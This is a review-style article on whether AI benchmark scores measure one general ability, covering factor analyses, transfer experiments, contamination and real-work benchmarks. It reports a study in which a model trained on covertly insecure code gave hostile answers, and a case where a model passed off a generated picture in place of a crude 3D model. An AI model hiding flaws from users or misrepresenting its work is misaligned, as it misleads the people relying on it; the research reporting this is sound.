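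Shared training data could also explain why scores correlate across subjects, but only if models differ in how much of it they have absorbed. If every model had learned equally well from the same text, they would all score the same, and there would be no differences to correlate. If one model is trained on twice as much of the web as another, its training data probably includes more history, chemistry and code, so it will do better in all three even if it learned each one separately.

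Models can also inherit their training from a shared base model. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,272 models on 56 academic subjects and found a median correlation of 0.916 between subjects. About 98 per cent of the models were community variants, most of them built on a small number of base models. A hundred variants of a strong base model will all be good at both law and physics, but they are not a hundred independent cases. Every question also had the same four-option format, so a model that handled it badly would lose points in all 56 subjects.

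The explanation most relevant to leading models is the one behind Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which each ability needs separate work and developers do all of it. An invented example shows why scores look the same there as in the "deep" world, where one ability governs everything. Let developer $i$'s score on test $j$ be

$$y_{ij} = b_i + u_{ij},$$

where $b_i$ is the developer's overall budget for data, computing and staff, and $u_{ij}$ is how much it happened to favour that test. If budgets have a variance of 4 and preferences a variance of 1, any two tests will correlate at $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. Replace the word "budget" with "general ability" and the equation is Spearman's. An analyst who sees only the scores would find a strong general factor in both worlds, and in the contingent one it would measure money.

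The pattern in $u_{ij}$ would differ between the deep and contingent worlds. In the most extreme deep world, developers can only raise the single ability, so their priorities should not affect $u_{ij}$. Claudiness is an effect of such priorities, and Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. This counts against the most extreme deep world, but a strong general ability with some specialisation would produce much the same pattern.

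### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Whether benchmarks have it is a narrower question than what causes a general factor, and easier to answer with data. Kearns traces this debate for language models back to around 2021. He explains that scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with scores on a history test. If all the scores correlate equally, there is no evidence that the mathematics tests measure mathematics in particular.

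Some recent data come close to that situation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and concludes that many of these benchmarks measure the same thing. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, the company whose leaderboard Zhu also used, so its result and Zhu's similar one are not independent.

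Kearns tried to recover distinct abilities with a statistical model in which a language model's size influences a few abilities, which in turn determine its scores. He obtained three substantial factors, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance, rather than one dominant factor. He credits the new statistical model for this, but his rescaling of the scores, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of each test, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When he left size out and kept only the rescaling, the figures were 41, 37 and 14 per cent. His abilities also predicted scores on tasks he had held back somewhat better than principal components did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

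Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure something that academic tests miss. Four of his 12 benchmarks were economic, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which covers work at a computer's command line. He set his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and applied two tests.

In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own after an adjustment for release date. By the rule Zhu had chosen, the data supported only one factor. The adjustment lowered the first factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the uncertainty range for this change ran from a fall of about 33 points to a rise of about 5.

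For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A model's average on those 11 explained 77 per cent of the variance. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81 per cent. The gain is small, but its uncertainty range excludes zero. The gain disappeared when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the scores seem to reflect more than one dimension, but not a specifically economic one. Because three economic benchmarks were always among the 11, the test doesn't show how well academic scores alone would predict performance on work tasks.

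In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used a model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. As in Zhu's analysis, a statistical model that included several abilities did better than one that included only one.

Sixteen questions could hardly be enough to predict a model's scores on 112 tasks if the tasks required unrelated abilities that varied independently from model to model. But Krumdick and colleagues already had 55 other models' scores on every task, so they knew which scores tend to rise and fall together. Their main analysis also left out reasoning models. The result shows that models differ from each other in a few regular ways, and they would also do so if developers all pursued the same goals.

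### What a decisive test would need

Epoch AI's proposal, to see whether scores on an unusual and uncontaminated benchmark follow the general factor, is the best starting point. The results would mean most if several conditions held together:

- Different developers trained the models independently, within a few months of each other and at similar cost, so that date, size and budget could not explain the pattern.
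- The tests appeared after training ended and did not resemble anything on the developers' list of goals.
- The tests had different formats and left room for scores to rise and fall, so that they shared neither an answer style nor a ceiling.
- The researchers published their predictions beforehand and held back whole families of tests at once, as Zhu recommends for the economic benchmarks.

The hardest condition to meet is having enough independent models, because only a few companies train leading systems from scratch. With ten independent models, a measured correlation of 0.5 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. Adding more versions from the same companies would make this range look narrower without adding much information. Better tests can't make up for the shortage of developers.

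If the general factor predicted scores even on such strange tests, it would be much harder to argue that the factor only measures how many known tests a developer has the resources to prepare for. Thomson's account would still be possible, since unfamiliar tests might draw on the same small abilities as familiar ones. To tell whether scores reflect one shared ability or many overlapping ones, researchers have to change a model's training in a single skill and see which other scores change.

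## Training experiments: whether learning one task helps with others

A developer with a large budget can improve a model on many tasks at once, which can look like a general ability when different models' scores are compared. An experiment avoids this problem by training only one of two copies of a model, for example on mathematics. The copies have the same size, age and earlier training, so if the trained copy also gets better at writing code, the mathematics training caused the improvement.

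If training a model on mathematics also improved skills that seem unrelated to it, that would support the idea that these skills draw on a shared ability. But the gains could have another cause, because mathematics training also teaches a model to reason at length and to put its answer where grading software can find it, and both habits help on many tests.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first examined more than 20 open models that developers had trained further for reasoning. The researchers compared each with the model it came from on four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning and four of tasks they call non-reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

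They summarise the results with a transferability index, which is a model's average percentage gain on one group of tests divided by its average percentage gain in mathematics, multiplied by 100. If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50 per cent and its scores on other reasoning tests rise by 10 per cent, the index is 20. A negative index means the model got worse outside mathematics.

Huan and colleagues conclude that most of the models did not transfer their gains to other fields, but their detailed results are more mixed. Nine models in the main comparison were trained to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Eight of them improved on other kinds of reasoning, but all nine got worse on the non-reasoning tests. All five models trained with reinforcement learning improved on other kinds of reasoning, and four also improved on the non-reasoning tests.

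This comparison is biased against imitation. Seven of the nine imitation models started from versions that already followed instructions well, so they had more of that ability to lose. The five reinforcement learning models all started from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In imitation training, a larger model wrote out solutions, and the copy learned to reproduce those that reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the copy made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward only for a correct final answer.

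| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare examinations | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
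| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score. Imitation helped nearly as much with mathematics but lowered six of the eight other scores. (The imitation column is for solutions that include long reasoning. A second version, trained on solutions without it, improved much less at mathematics and also lost ground on all four non-reasoning tests.)

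The largest changes probably come more from the form of the answers than from ability. The original model scored 10.7 per cent on the multiple-choice planning test, which is lower than guessing would normally achieve, so it was probably giving answers that the software couldn't score. Leaving out this test would cut the reinforcement learning model's index for other reasoning from about 80 to about 15, and the imitation model's to about zero. The same problem can make a loss look too large. A model that guessed whether statements were false would be right about half the time, so a score of 2.3 per cent can't be due to lost knowledge alone.

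The reinforcement learning model's gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are the more convincing evidence of transfer. It gained less than 3 points on the healthcare examinations, which presumably depend more on remembered facts. Training on mathematics seems to have improved the model's problem-solving without adding much to its factual knowledge. The strictest separate-skills view, that every subject needs its own training, does not predict the gains in science and programming. But both subjects also require calculation and logic, so they may be close enough to mathematics to benefit.

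### Why imitation did more harm

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to imitation changing the model's behaviour in many places where mathematics didn't require it. They measured how far each trained copy's next-token probabilities had moved from the original model's, on a scale where zero means no change. On the instruction-following test, the figure was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of the solutions without long reasoning.

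One example is a request for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting. Only 14 tokens in the reinforcement learning model's reply had a different rank in the original model's list of likely next tokens. The imitation model's reply had 158 such tokens, including many instances of "wait" and "alternatively", words more suited to working through a hard equation.

Their measurements of internal activity fit the explanation less well, because the size of the shift did not predict the damage to performance. On the non-reasoning tests, activity shifted by similar amounts after reinforcement learning (36.9) and imitation with long reasoning (38.2), but the average scores were 53.2 and 21.1. The other imitation model's activity shifted about three times as far (113.7), yet it scored 29.0, higher than the long-reasoning model.

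A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports more specifically that transfer depends on whether a model trains on text it produced itself, which researchers call on-policy training. Reinforcement learning is on-policy because it rewards the model's own attempts. Supervised training can also be on-policy, and the study finds that skills transfer in that case too. A model that copies another model's solutions has to adopt that model's wording and habits along with the mathematics.

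### Smaller steps and longer training

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. Huan and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. The two methods calculate their updates differently, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but some of the harm may have come from the higher rate.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the harm imitation training does to a model's general abilities, though some harm sometimes remains. The model still learns the new field about as well. They also tried several other remedies, including their own method of changing how much each token counts in training, but none eliminated the trade-off.

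*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a Llama model with eight billion weights. Higher learning rates could bring larger gains on the new task, but they caused substantial losses in other abilities. In the paper's experiments with Qwen models, losses in different earlier abilities were strongly correlated. Skills can therefore decline together simply because training changes the weights too much, which is a reason for caution in interpreting cases where skills improve together.

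The length of training also matters. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, a model that imitates long worked solutions can at first get worse in other fields, then recover and improve as training continues. The outcome also depends on the quality of the solutions and the ability of the original model. Huan and colleagues trained their imitation models for one and a half passes through the data, so they may have stopped too early.

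Training a model to imitate example answers can make it much worse at other tasks. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 percentage points in general capabilities after such training. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), a Llama model with eight billion parameters was trained on worked mathematics solutions and got worse in all 14 subjects of an academic test. Its scores fell by 12.0 per cent in engineering and 5.7 per cent in physics, but only 0.4 per cent in biology.

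On either reading, we would expect the opposite order, with engineering and physics benefiting most from mathematics. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how skills are related. They show that a training method can disrupt abilities a model already had, which can hide any benefit from the new skill.

### Training on the test itself

A developer who wants a better score can also train on material that resembles the test. In an early attempt to measure this, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k in 2024, a set of new school mathematics problems in the same style as an existing test, GSM8K, and of similar difficulty. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had seen the old ones or close copies. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

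Leading models have since shown clear signs of contamination on SWE-bench Verified, another test, made up of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them tested a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not name. Zheng, Lin and colleagues quote another OpenAI finding, that Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and correct solution when given only the task's identification number. These cases show that some test material had leaked, but not how much it contributed to either model's total score.

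Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured the advantage of leaked questions directly. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's official training questions and another on the test questions themselves, then gave both copies the test. If $A_{\text{train}}$ and $A_{\text{test}}$ are the two copies' accuracies, the Oracle Performance Gap is

$$\frac{A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{train}}}{A_{\text{test}}} .$$

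With reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a seven-billion-weight Qwen model scored 68.8 per cent before training and 74.0 per cent after training on either set. On a healthcare test it rose from 52.2 per cent to 75.2 with the training questions and 75.6 with the test questions. With imitation, the MATH scores were 42.0 and 64.2 per cent, a gap of 35 per cent. (Both imitation scores were below the original model's 68.8, another case of the damage described above.)

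Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test questions are so alike that an unseen question no longer tests generalisation. But reinforcement learning may also be a poor way to memorise, because the model receives only a reward for each attempt, which carries much less information than a written solution. With a tenth of the training questions, the Qwen model scored 73.6 per cent on MATH. That fits the idea that training mainly brought out an ability the model already had, and that any reasonable sample of questions could have done so.

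To see how far the gains extended, the researchers trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, arranged by how much their subject matter differed from that of the training problems. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
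| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The larger model's fall of 2.5 points on the farthest group is only two problems out of 80, so it is unclear whether training really hurt it there. The decline with distance is more convincing because it appears in both models. The separate-skills reading predicts this decline, although Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a very narrow set of training problems.

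The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. Models trained on hard problems did well on easier ones, but models trained on easy problems did less well on harder ones. Five models, each trained on one level of difficulty, averaged between 78.6 and 80.1 per cent overall. But on the hardest problems, the model trained on that level beat the average of the other four by 9.1 points. Part of this lead may come from memory, since the model had trained on those same problems.

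In a final test, Chen and colleagues changed a rule of mathematics and stated the new rule in the question. For example, if addition comes before multiplication, $2 + 3 \times 4$ is 20 instead of 14. The seven-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 74.8 per cent on ordinary problems to 41.2 per cent on the altered ones, and in one example it didn't apply a new order of operations at all. This failure is like applying the old hotel limit after it has changed, except that here the question states the new rule. The comparison includes only models already trained with reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training made them less flexible.

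### Three tasks from one codebase

If learning one task helps with others, the benefit should be easiest to see when the tasks are nearly the same. JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, describes such a test in *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026). The company created three types of task from the code of Django, an open-source toolkit for making websites.

Suppose a method (a small unit of a program) adds up the items on an expense claim. In the first task, the model writes the method from a description. In the second, it finishes a half-written version. In the third, it repairs a broken version using an error message. The suite has 3,180 training samples and 359 test samples, and an answer counts only if it passes Django's own tests on the first try.

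JetBrains trained several models, each on one of these tasks. Each model became much better at the task it was trained on, but improvements on the other two were weak or inconsistent, and some scores fell. The models also did not consistently improve on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

*Don’t Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* tested models that other developers had trained for SWE-bench. Django supplies almost half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so these models had a good chance to become better at working with its code. Yet none improved on all three Django tasks and LiveCodeBench. Losses outnumbered gains overall, and only DeepSWE-Preview had more gains than losses. The paper argues that developers should use a much wider range of tests before claiming general improvement.

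This is some of the best evidence that models learn separate skills, because a person who had learned to repair Django's methods would probably also get better at writing them. But JetBrains trained its own models on example answers, and the disruption caused by imitating those answers may have cancelled some of the benefit. The models trained for SWE-bench had learned to search through files and correct their work over many steps, whereas the Django tasks required a complete answer at once. A model could have become a better programmer when working in steps and still do badly when it had to answer at once.

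### Narrow data during pre-training

Most of these experiments change a model already trained on a broad collection of text. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model with 0.6 billion weights from scratch under four conditions. In two of them, the first half of training used narrower data, meant to imitate the effects of preparing for benchmarks, and the second half used the same varied data as the other conditions.

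They examined the weights of these four models, using a statistic that other researchers have linked to how well a network has learned. They did not report test scores for the models. The table shows the share of weight matrices (the grids of numbers that make up the network) that were in the range they consider healthy when training ended.

| Condition | Share in the healthy range |
|---|---|
| Varied data throughout | 78.6% |
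| Varied data, with a learning rate that stayed high | 61.2% |
| A tenth of the early data, repeated ten times | 81.3% |
| Early data rewritten in common words and standard forms | 77.2% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the model recovers from repetition but that loss of variety has a lasting effect. On this measure, that effect is only 1.4 points, compared with 17.4 for changing the learning rate. They also found differences in individual layers, but those too are properties of the weights.

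Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that the statistic measures ability. Removing repeated instructions from a model's training data lowered the healthy share from 61.6 to 58.9 per cent but improved the model's scores in four of five groups of tests.

Zou and colleagues also compared existing models that handle images and have four billion weights. AndesVL scored 87.8 on questions about charts, compared with 84.6 for Qwen3-VL, but only 27.1 on a test of visual mathematics, where Qwen3-VL scored 51.6. Narrow training could produce this uneven profile, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers describe this part of their work as correlational.

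### From small open models to leading ones

Most of the models in these controlled experiments had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights, and researchers trained them on one subject or a few tasks. Leading models are much more capable before this training starts, and their developers train them on many kinds of task at once. The size of an effect in a small model is therefore a poor estimate of its size in a leading one.

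Imitation training probably does less damage to larger models. Huan and colleagues examined two sizes of S1.1, a model trained on worked solutions. On non-reasoning tests, the version with 7 billion weights had a transferability index of −166, while the version with 32 billion had −37. On other reasoning tests, the larger version improved and the smaller one got worse. Studies of forgetting have also found that larger models generally lose less.

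The effect of model size on useful transfer is less clear. A larger model may have more internal features that several skills share, so that improving one skill helps the others. But it may also already have most of the good behaviors that Qwen3-14B learned from reinforcement learning on mathematics, which would leave less to gain. None of these experiments measured either effect in a leading model.

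They also don't test Amodei's claim that varied training produces broad generalisation, since a model trained only on mathematics gets no such variety. A better test would be to train copies of one model on 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total amount of training, and compare them on a kind of task that none had practised. If variety produces general learning, the copy trained on the most kinds of task should do best, even when the new task is unlike any it trained on.

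### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also master a task without learning the principle behind it. Johannes Kepler could describe the planets' paths as ellipses long before Isaac Newton explained them by a force,

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Someone who knows only the ellipses can predict where a planet will be. Someone who knows the force can also work out what would happen if the planet had a different mass or another star passed nearby.

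In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets and tested what kind of knowledge it had acquired. They used an inductive bias probe, which means they gave the model a few data points from a new task and examined how it extrapolated. Many rules can fit a few data points, so the rule the model's predictions follow shows what it had learned before.

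In an invented example, the force on a planet is 100 at distance 1 and 25 at distance 2, and the model has to predict the force at distance 3. Three rules fit both data points. Newton's law gives $100/9 \approx 11.1$, a rule that divides the force by four each time the distance increases by 1 gives 6.25, and a straight line gives −50. A model that had learned Newton's law from the orbits should favour 11.1.

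The trained model predicted paths very accurately, but its force predictions did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues used software to search for a formula that matched those force predictions, and the result made no physical sense. They also found that models that do better on such tests of whether they have learned the underlying laws also do better when trained for new tasks that depend on those laws.

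The experiment shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee an understanding that transfers to other tasks. But its model did not need to represent forces, because it only had to predict paths and nobody intervened to change them. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires an agent to cope with interventions on its environment. The model was also trained only on orbits, while a leading language model is trained on text that includes many explanations of gravity.

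*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the experiment failed to produce Newtonian forces, even with a network the size of GPT-2 and up to 20 billion tokens of data. It focuses on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a network to learn some patterns rather than others that fit the data equally well. If changing these biases can lead a transformer to represent forces, then the original failure reflects how that network learned, rather than a limit on what a network can learn from prediction.

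### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Narrow training sometimes has effects far outside its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The trained model gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data said the insecure code was for a computer security class.

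This result is weaker support for the shared-ability reading than it seems. Training on one task changed answers on many others, but the model did not need any new ability to write a hostile answer. It had learned to imitate many kinds of writing in pre-training, and the new examples apparently made one kind more likely. To become better at chemistry, a model has to correctly answer questions it previously got wrong, and changing the attitude its answers express would not achieve that.

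The result does show that a model's behaviour in different subjects can depend on the same internal features. That makes the successful transfer from mathematics harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning may also have changed a general habit. If it trained Qwen3-14B to reason longer before answering, science and programming scores could rise without any improvement in the model's ability to learn. Researchers could check this by giving the original model clear instructions to reason at length in the required format, with a few examples. If its science and programming scores then matched the trained copy's, most of the transfer would have come from the habit.

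## Performance in real work and physical settings

A manager who asks for a report on travel spending may not say which months to cover, and may change her mind when she sees a draft. The employee has to find the right files among old ones, ask about anything unclear and keep the work going for days. Most tests leave all of this out. A model that could do this work reliably in many offices would be adapting well, but the manager couldn't tell why it succeeded, because she can't give the same job to ten models under identical conditions and doesn't know whether the developer had already trained the model on thousands of similar reports.

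Researchers regain some experimental control by turning finished jobs into fixed tasks with a known human result. But by then someone has already worked out what the client wanted and gathered the files, so the tasks leave out that part of the work.

### Office tasks that professionals judge

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker needs a price quote, and the model has to search the web for the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

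Other members of the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's without being told which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer its work or call it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models in the first round, with 47.6 per cent on the 220 public tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

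Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that only matched the experts would score above 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of its comparisons, tied 14 per cent and lost 26 per cent. Its score of 74 per cent is well above the 57 per cent that an equally matched worker would get with the same share of ties (43 per cent wins plus 14 per cent ties). However, two experts agree on only 71 per cent of judgements, and some graders may have recognised a model's style (Grok's answers occasionally included its name).

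Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run newer models on GDPval tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. Brand and Burnham wrote in February that this version uses an AI judge to compare models only with each other, so the results don't show how the newer models compare with professionals.

GDPval gives the model everything it needs in the prompt, and it leaves out work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they supplied less context. Models also needed direction about how to work. GPT-5 could check its own files but rarely did so unprompted, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt that told it to convert its files into images and inspect them removed the squares, and raised the share of runs in which it inspected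 its work from 15 to 97 per cent.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on 240 projects from freelancers, most of whom had already done the work for a client. The projects include making a 3D model and animations for a set of earbuds, and arranging a song for particular instruments. The freelancers took 29 hours per project on average, although half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's. The model succeeds if a majority judge its work at least as good and think a reasonable client would accept it.

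At launch, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, or six of them. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, because evaluators had then judged only 218 of its projects.)

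Some of this rise came from better working conditions. The first models had an hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham, and a budget of $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both worked under the July conditions, but Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often. Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, but it also cost more to run, so most of the difference between their scores probably comes from the model.

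Fable 5 still fails on five out of six projects, and some failures are easy to miss. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and submit realistic pictures of its 3D model. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and had no surface textures.

The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge. The judge's scores matched human scores for older models, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25 per cent. Catching the fake bathroom picture requires opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it, a kind of computer use that the AI systems doing the projects are also bad at. A client without the skill to check the files could make the same mistake.

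### Why the two scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Text, spreadsheets and other office files | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Success | Graders prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | As good as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it |
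| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best 2026 score | 74% (February) | 15.8% (July) |

The scores in the last row come from different models, but GPT-5.2 was run on both tests. It scored 71 per cent on GDPval and, with less reasoning effort, 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index.

Brand and Burnham attribute the difference partly to the longer projects. The Center for AI Safety's later results are evidence against this, because success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models finish in minutes some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly.

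The type of output probably matters more. Writing a quote requires little beyond text and numbers, while an animator has to see whether a movement looks right and hear whether it fits the voiceover. Models are also at a disadvantage because the test computers run Linux, which rules out Photoshop and some other standard design programs. They have to use free alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable.

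Neither test covers the manager's vague request. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham discuss, does simulate a cluttered office by adding duplicate files and documents from unrelated projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 30 per cent. This low score can't be attributed to the clutter alone, because the tasks come from banking, consulting and law, and an AI model marks the answers against a list of required facts.

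### Mathematics that nobody had solved

An office task or an unsolved mathematical problem may closely resemble something in a model's training, but the answer to the unsolved problem can't have been there. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes 68 problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from the hundreds of open questions Paul Erdős left. Bloom looked for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and all 68 were open in August 2026.

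The model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

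Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different setups.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first two rows are the problems from the official run. Astra could solve them nearly every time at modest cost, so the official result was not luck. It was inconsistent on three others, and 172 attempts at the remaining 63 problems produced no solutions. Nobody could have predicted which problems would fall into each group.

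Astra's 3 per cent score may understate its mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Those solutions weren't limited to a fixed budget or number of attempts, so the total isn't comparable with Astra's score.

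These solutions can't be explained by recall of the answer, but they may still depend heavily on familiar methods. Human mathematicians also rely on such methods, and a proof can be new even if it uses only known techniques.

### Research without an exact check

Lean checks whether a model's proof is correct. Most research has no such check, and the researcher must also decide which experiments are worth running. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of research, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data.

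Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for computing. They could use the web but could not find the answers there. The original authors then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave the results for the personas paper a 2 and those for the other paper a 1.

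The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled those the original authors started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small data sets, many of them artificial or chosen by hand, and dropped them after weak results. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

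A separate AI reviewer gave the agents plenty of criticism. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents abandoned some claims when the evidence went against them, but they rarely designed a better experiment. Instead, they usually added caveats until the claims were narrow enough to defend.

On the freelance projects, by contrast, the critic improved results. A worker can redraw a crude floor plan without changing the rest of the job, whereas replacing a badly chosen data set means redoing much of the study. Criticism may help mainly when the model can fix the fault without changing its plan. In the tests of changing rules, GPT-6 Sol likewise kept to its old rule despite contrary evidence.

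The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, and no human outsider tried the same questions in six days, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to lack of time. The unspent budgets suggest that time was not the main problem. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness failed in much the same ways, so the failures were not due solely to Claude or its harness.

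### Robots in new homes

Kitchens are much less orderly than ARC-AGI-3's games. A drawer may stick, a cup may be wet, and households keep their plates in different places. *π0.5* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a vision-language-action model for such conditions. The model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

The company ran all its experiments in surroundings that were not in the training data. It used mock homes for repeatable comparisons and three real homes for the most realistic test. The tasks had several stages, which makes reliability much harder to achieve. A robot that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step chore only about 60 per cent of the time ($0.95^{10}$).

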